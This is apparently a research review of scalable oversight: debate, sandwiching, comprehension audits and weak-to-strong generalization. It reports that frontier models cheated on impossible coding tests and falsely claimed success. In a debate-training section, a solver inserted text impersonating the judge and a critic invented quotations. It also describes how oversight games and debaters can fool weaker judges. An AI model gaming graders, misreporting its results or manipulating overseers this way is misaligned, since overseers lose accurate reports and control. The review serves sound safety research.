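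Copies of one model share their parameters and training data, so they may repeat a mistake across many papers. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model would always pass and a scheming model would pass with a probability of 50%. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, the probability falls only to about 9%. A reader who treated the papers as independent would then underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of about 90, even if each paper reported its own test accurately.

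Some of this is already happening. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, and many like them are still fairly easy to catch. Later errors could plausibly be subtler, but that is a forecast, and researchers can't easily count errors that nobody has found.

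Scientists make mistakes, and someone usually corrects them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of iteration works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. They think it fails for alignment because a developer who trusts an overconfident safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

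That is a good reply for the final decision to deploy, but not for all the work that comes before it. Developers can try alignment methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to see, and discard the ones that fail. But they can't test this way whether a method still works on a model more capable than its judges. In most other sciences, iteration remains a safeguard, though a slow one, as the 18 years between Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory suggest. It also relies on later researchers having different blind spots from earlier ones, and copies of one AI model may all have the same blind spots.

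### Rubrics and experiments in place of a judge

Developers can also try to turn a fuzzy judgement into a crisper one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) does this for research plans. A model reads published papers and extracts from each a research goal and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good plan for that goal should meet. A second model then writes plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it grades them against the rubrics. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The grader is no more capable than the writer, but only the grader is given the rubric.

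In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. They also approved 84% of the rubrics used for grading. Once the rubrics exist, grading another plan takes almost no extra work, which makes this a promising use of limited expert time. But nobody ran the experiments in the plans, so the evidence that the trained model's plans are better is expert preference. A plan may also score badly if it takes a good approach that the paper's authors never considered.

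*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results instead. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The benchmark measures how much computation the model needs to reach an expert's score, and a model that needs half as much as the expert gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempt on each problem by 24 recruited experts. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

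This looks like the opposite of the result on safety proposals, but the tasks differ. Sherburn fixes the problem in advance, and models may be weakest at choosing which problem to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

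*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged AI research proposals against later publications. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 2026 publications in the same fields. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Publication records are an easy source of labels, but they reward a model for predicting what will be popular, and an excellent idea that nobody pursued that year counts as a miss.

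Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, answer Bowkis and colleagues directly. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce each fault in a small model, and the benchmarks decided whether a method worked. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

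closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting one weak test. The agents never saw the test questions, and they had to write up each method before learning its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

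These methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had made proposals for. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

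Under that arrangement, the expert's judgement comes earlier, and one decision about a benchmark can replace thousands of decisions about individual methods. This saves a great deal of labour if the benchmark is good. But if a test of honesty doesn't really measure honesty, every method the agents optimise against it has the same flaw, including methods from agents that search for better weak-to-strong training. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the metrics too, which would return the hard judgement to the system under review.

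### Audits of what researchers understand

People may lose track of AI research well before it becomes too difficult for them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of output will overwhelm reviewers first. This is Shlegeris's point about having many actions to review and a small budget for each. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin et al. found that output had grown while human review comments per line had declined.

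Under one proposal, independent auditors pick out important pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the researchers responsible. The audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis, and the researchers can't use AI during it. Together, the researchers must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how it was produced, and be familiar with the findings and analysis. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything.

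Auditors would need to examine only a sample. A team that didn't understand 30% of its work would have about a 3% chance of passing ten audits of randomly chosen pieces. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check AI output more carefully if they know they may have to explain it.

An audit of this kind tests the researchers' understanding rather than whether the result is right. A team could explain an experiment well and still share the misconception that spoils it. The standard also doesn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry currently understands, but the most difficult judgements in research on whether a model is safe depend on those causes.

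## Improving the labels: assisted judges and debate

If the company gives its engineers an AI assistant, it needs to know whether their labels have improved, but for the hardest patches nobody has correct answers to check the labels against. Researchers therefore test such methods on questions that someone other than the labeler can answer.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such experiment, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. Experts score the result only at the end, or researchers check it against an answer key. This puts the ordinary people in the position everyone may be in once models know more than any expert.

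Bowman and colleagues ran the first demonstration, using a 52-billion-parameter chat model that often made mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. A second group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The second group had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

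| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, mostly because they learned how to check its answers. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it. On MMLU, some turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself.

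They also believed some false claims that were stated confidently. The weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong, so a developer couldn't have used that confidence to identify the reliable labels. The experiment was also easier than real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well without the model, which kept the setup valid but may have made the assistance look more useful.

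The contractor paid at least $20 an hour, so five minutes of assisted judgement cost about $1.67 in wages. A full reading of the story takes 15 to 30 minutes and costs $5 to $10. One assisted judgement is much cheaper, but a vote among four people costs $6.67, about as much as one person reading the whole story.

### How a debate works

A wrong or dishonest assistant can mislead the person it assists. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed adding an opponent. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, each replying to the other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each copy has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

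Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000 and the other denies it. The judge has no time for 1,023 additions. The judge asks the first debater for the subtotal of each half of the list and checks that the two add up to 50,000. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and the opponent points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After ten splits, which take the judge ten additions, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can catch the error by looking it up.

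*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* represents a debate as a series of alternating arguments c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ, after which the judge decides whether they prove that *y* is the answer to *x*. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a polynomial-time judge can in principle decide any problem in PSPACE. That result assumes perfect play by the debaters, but the paper argues that theory should focus on what models can learn to do.

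### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Most of the early experiments used questions about stories from QuALITY. The researchers hide the story from the judge and assign each debater one of two answers. The debaters, who can read the story, make their case with quotations, and software marks the quotations that really appear in it. After a few rounds the judge chooses an answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and takes questions from the judge. They may also compare debate with a judge who gets no help.

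Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't improve the accuracy of human judges. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had better results with skilled human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many mistakes in consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued instead of people.

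A year later, debate did work with models as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy and a weaker model reached 76%. With neither the debate nor the story, they scored 60% and 48%, close to guessing. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for on these questions.

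*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the test to mathematics, code, logic and images, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. It consistently beat direct answering only when the judge couldn't see the text that the debaters could read. On other tasks the results were mixed, and some judges did just as well answering the question without a debate.

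Consultancy is therefore a fairly weak baseline. Beating it shows that a judge does better with two advocates than with one who is wrong half the time, but does not show whether the judge needed advocates at all.

### Hidden information and missing skill

When a judge can't see a story, one genuine quotation can supply a missing fact that anyone who reads English can use. But a judge who lacks skill may have all the facts and still not know what follows from them. For example, an engineer could read every line of the Bun port and still miss the libuv bug. A debater could help by quoting the library's documentation, but the engineer would still have to work out how the library's rules interact with Rust's, while an opponent offered a plausible reason why they don't interact.

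Experiments that hide a text from the judge may therefore overstate how much debate would help in research and software. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate between models not trained to debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who lacked expertise but had no text hidden from them. They ran five experiments with 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

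Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate corrected some mistakes, but it left judges only about eight points better than guessing, so a developer who trained a model on such labels would have to treat them as weak. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence that what judges learned from the debate carried over.

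The two sides in these debates wrote at most 600 words between them, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That would fit into the company's three minutes per patch, but in a real dispute about a patch the engineer would also have to go back to the code. Combining several human judges' votes by weighting them raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but took several times as much human time.

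Models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of models didn't help significantly. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which fits the worry about shared blind spots in automated research.

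All these comparisons depend on the details of a particular debate format. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that such experiments don't generalize to other methods of oversight. They propose a common measure, the agent score difference, for how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. If a method showed no such difference, a model would gain nothing from honesty, even if the judges were accurate.

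### Training models through debate

The debaters in the studies above were mostly not trained to debate. Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and Google DeepMind has since tested it as one on a capable model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts serve as rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

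A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model acted as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic argued against it, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the votes accepted the answer, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge was not trained. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

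Without a critic, the solver soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

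The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points isn't much. The stability is worth more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to its level with the standard judge, though the solver's replies included text in capitals and accusations against the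 critic.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the correct answers. It learned to recognise correct solutions quite well, but improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. Persuasion is a different skill, and the judge may have added to the difficulty by being inconsistent or slow to change its verdict. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

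Debate training needs no human time per judgement when a model is the judge, but it needs more computation, because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Mathematics is also a favourable test because its answers can be checked. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefit carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

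### Obfuscated arguments

In the example with 1,024 numbers, the opponent always knew which half was wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 a problem that arises when the opponent can't locate the error. A dishonest debater might argue that a patch is secure by making 100 claims about different parts of the program, one of which is false. The opponent may have good reason to think the patch is insecure without being able to find the false claim. If it picks one claim at random for the judge to examine, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound claim and an opponent who seems to be objecting without good reason.

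This is hopeless if the opponent has to find the flaw, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules. In their prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks the argument into steps, and an estimator only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The prover may then challenge one estimate, and the debate moves on to that step. An honest estimator that can't locate the flaw can give every step a probability of 99%. If the 100 steps are independent, the whole argument then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the prover has to show that one particular estimate is too low.

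But an honest prover with a sound argument of 100 steps would face the same 99% estimates, and it would be hard to convince a judge that one of them should have been 100%. The method therefore works only for questions that have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probability of each step changes slightly. An honest debater might have to look for a more stable argument than the first one it finds, and sometimes there may be none. Irving adds that the first debater must know how to answer the claims correctly. Nobody has shown that most important questions in research or security meet these conditions.

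Irving also says that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from the results is only weak evidence that they didn't occur. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) states that its safety case still needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. The case also requires good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour.

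### How oversight changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues ask how the chance of successful oversight falls as models pull ahead of their overseers. They treat oversight as a game and rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Under the standard formula, the overseer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − G)/400))

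where G is the overseer's rating and M is the rating of the model under supervision. Equal players each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Within a certain range, a model's rating in an oversight game rises linearly with its general ability, at a slope that differs from game to game. The rating is flat below that range, where the model can't play the game at all, and above it, where extra ability makes no difference.

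They also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Suppose a game gives the supervisor an advantage worth 400 rating points, and the final model is rated 800 points above the first supervisor. Supervising it in one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each is an even contest, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four equal steps all succeed 33% of the time, but eight all succeed only 27% of the time, because there are more chances to fail.

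The estimated success rates for nested oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden opponents), 10% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Backdoor Code is the closest to the company's patches, and its success rate is far too low to rely on.

The debate figure looks better than it is, since the honest side would win half the time even if the judge tossed a coin. It also comes from a game between unequal players, whereas in Irving's proposal the two debaters are equally capable and only the judge is weaker. These figures are extrapolated from games between current models, and a different game or a better-trained overseer could change them substantially.

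### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, debated the prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI risk, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or any much like them, probably can't align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

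They also disagree about institutions. If Yudkowsky is right, even a sound debate protocol might fail because nobody would apply it carefully enough. Pessimists also argue more directly that a debater that plans well enough to be really useful might notice that it could win by hacking the judge's computer or manipulating the judge, while one that can't plan like that may be too weak to matter. But a model could be useful for research without being able to break out of its environment. Still, the critic in DeepMind's experiment invented quotations, which is a small example of a debater finding an easier way to win than being right.

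Irving's work is conditionally optimistic. The plan is to specify what the debaters and the judge must be able to do, prove that honesty wins under those conditions, and then test whether real models and people meet them. Christiano, his co-author on the original debate proposal, is less hopeful about any single method. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His view seems to fit the evidence better than either confidence or despair, since the experiments so far cover modest capability gaps between judge and model.

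### Do the laboratories use any of this?

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The public record on debate is consistent with that. The most ambitious debate training run was a DeepMind research experiment on mathematics problems, which used a model well below the company's best.

The claim is harder to defend if "such protocols" includes any AI help for the judge. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in 2024, it said it was beginning to build similar models into the labelling process for its own training, but this was a statement of intent, and OpenAI gave no figures on how many labels were affected. Anthropic has trained Claude partly on AI feedback for years, and at the Bun project copies of Claude reviewed one another's changes to software that people use. None of these cases involved two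 models defending opposite answers before a judge.

AI labs may also do more than they publish. Tom Reed asked Irving how OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, and Irving guessed that their plans involve some character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.

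## Training on poor labels: weak-to-strong generalization

The company can also train a model on its three-minute reviews as they are and hope that the model becomes more accurate than the reviewers. If the model already has a lot of knowledge about insecure code, even labels with many mistakes might be enough to elicit it. But the model might also learn to repeat the mistakes.

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised an experiment to measure this trade-off without waiting for models that outperform people.

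### A small model as the supervisor

In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the unreliable reviewer. The researchers fine-tune it on correct labels for half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. These are called weak labels because some of them are wrong. The researchers fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels and compare its answers to new questions with the correct ones. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score, the ceiling, estimates how well the large model can do with perfect supervision.

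The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. A PGR of 1 means only that the student matched the ceiling model, which in this example still gets one question in five wrong. The ratio also doesn't show how much accuracy the student gained, since 0.75 could mean 15 points or 1.5.

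The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had no training beyond pretraining. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

Students almost always beat their supervisors on 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and science. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap, which is encouraging if models are going to pull further ahead of people.

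The trend was the opposite on chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as students grew. Burns and colleagues also tried increasing model size in steps. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This improved results a lot in chess, a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task.

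That task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Developers use such predictions as rewards when they train chat assistants, so it is the closest of the three to ordinary practice. It also had the worst results, with a PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when student and supervisor were close in size. An extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find better techniques.

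### Training the student to trust itself

Their most successful technique for language tasks was a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the label it trains on:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's answer

The student's answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero, so early training mostly follows the weak labels. It rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

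Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that a patch is secure, while the student's prediction favours secure. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3, but the confidence loss allows it to keep predicting that the patch is secure.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

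The rounding step would work poorly on the patches. Half the answers in each language dataset were correct, so the researchers set the cut-off to make half of the student's answers positive. For less balanced tasks, they recommend estimating the proportion of positives from the weak labels. But if the three-minute check finds only 20 of 200 vulnerable patches, a cut-off based on those labels would push the student towards finding only 20 too.

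### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of 0. As the research group EleutherAI points out, weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student not fitting those labels too well. It has to fit the correct labels but not the wrong ones.

This can happen if the student's internal representation makes the truth easier to express than the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. A small model's mistakes may come from quirks in how it represents text that a large model has no simple way to reproduce.

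The researchers also varied the kind of mistakes in the labels. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could imitate it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. In another, they took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the first supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

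Students still learned some of the real supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this explanation for tasks with numerical answers:

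student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels. The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit.

Suppose a student can only predict bug counts proportional to a patch's length. Two patches have 100 and 200 lines and contain one and two bugs, but the supervisor labels them as having three and two. The student fits those labels best at 1.4 bugs per 100 lines, so it predicts 1.4 and 2.8. The supervisor's mean squared error is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2, and the misfit between the student's predictions and the labels is (1.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.6. The student's error is (0.4² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.4, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student does worse than the supervisor on the second patch but much better on average.

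The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of answers as a point in space. The answers the student can learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the weak labels. If the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and also contains the truth, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's point to each.

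These conditions are restrictive. The region is convex when developers train only a model's last, linear layer, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the truth, at least approximately. If it can only approximate the truth, the bound gains a small error term. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, the setting of most weak-to-strong experiments. When the region isn't convex, the extended result covers mixtures of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as more models are added.

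In experiments on predicting molecular properties such as solubility, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest using this relation to choose among several weak supervisors, although that requires estimating each supervisor's true error.

The researchers also reversed the roles in simulations, making the model with the poorer representation the student. Misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost. A developer therefore can't tell just from a student's disagreement with its labels whether the student has improved. The bigger model also isn't always the better student. When the researchers sharply cut the pretraining data, the larger network learned a worse representation than the smaller one.

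### Errors that more weak labels can't remove

The theorem guarantees that the student improves, but the student may still be wrong, as it was in the example. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether enough weak labels would remove the remaining error.

One analysis treats a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different styles of answering. Perfect fine-tuning would change only how often the model uses each one. The weak labels reflect the desired mix but also contain the small model's flaws. Under these assumptions, training the strong model directly on weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because the strong model learns some of these flaws.

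A common alternative is label refinement. Developers show the strong model a few weakly labelled examples, have it write new labels, and then train on those. The new labels have the strong model's quality, but the model has to infer the desired concept, such as a style, from flawed examples. If it starts with odds of nine to one against the desired style, and the examples in its prompt favour that style by 20 to one, the odds become 20 to nine in favour. About 31% of the new labels then still have the wrong style, and producing more labels with equally informative prompts doesn't change that share.

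Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third procedure can avoid both errors. It sorts the strong model's outputs by concept, finds the group that best matches the weak labels and builds the final model from that group. The small model's flaws never enter the training data, because the weak labels are used only to pick the group. In a small test, the researchers tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a particular persona. Direct training lowered its accuracy, refinement kept the accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, and the third procedure transferred the persona while keeping the accuracy. The test had only two personas to separate. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the relevant concepts would be much harder to identify.

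### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

Developers can also discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when labels were about 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 80%, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

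Their student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and common-sense questions about a text (CosmosQA). The table shows the PGR of each method.

| Supervisor and task | Weak labels alone | With confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
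| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best every time, but Lang and colleagues trained its classifier on ground truth from another set of science questions, to which the other methods in the table had no access. The classifier also has to work on the new task. Given one question the strong model could answer and one it couldn't, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on SciQ but 48% of the time on mathematical word problems, slightly below chance. The company would therefore need some reliable labels for a task fairly close to vulnerability detection.

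*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes filtering weak labels with a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations which labels are correct. The student trains on the labels predicted to be correct, and can then supervise a stronger model in the same way.

### Nine agents look for a better method

By 2026 researchers had proposed many such methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports Anthropic's test of whether AI agents could find better ones. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both models are small enough that each training run takes less than two hours.

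The study used three testbeds, in which every question had two possible answers. The models had to decide which of two chat replies people prefer, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a program solves a coding task. Each testbed included test questions similar to the training questions and others from different or harder sources.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting answers without any labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best performance gap recovered (PGR) by any of these methods on chat preferences was 0.23.

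Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings through a forum and exchanged code. They chose their own experiments and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours in total. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

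That is probably not much cheaper than the human work. At $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in Chen and colleagues' later study, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, excluding compute. The agents got a much better result in less time, but they could invent methods, while the researchers had only tuned existing ones.

The agents' setup also affected their results. Each agent in the main run had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In earlier trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence from proposal to plan to code. When they could choose their own steps, they often tested an idea with little compute before starting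 a full training run.

### Estimating the true labels

One method the agents found reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating how likely each weak label is to be right. For each pair of chat replies, A and B, it first prompts the strong model, before any fine-tuning, to pick the better reply, using several wordings of the prompt and both orders of the replies. The model's average preference gives an initial probability that A is better.

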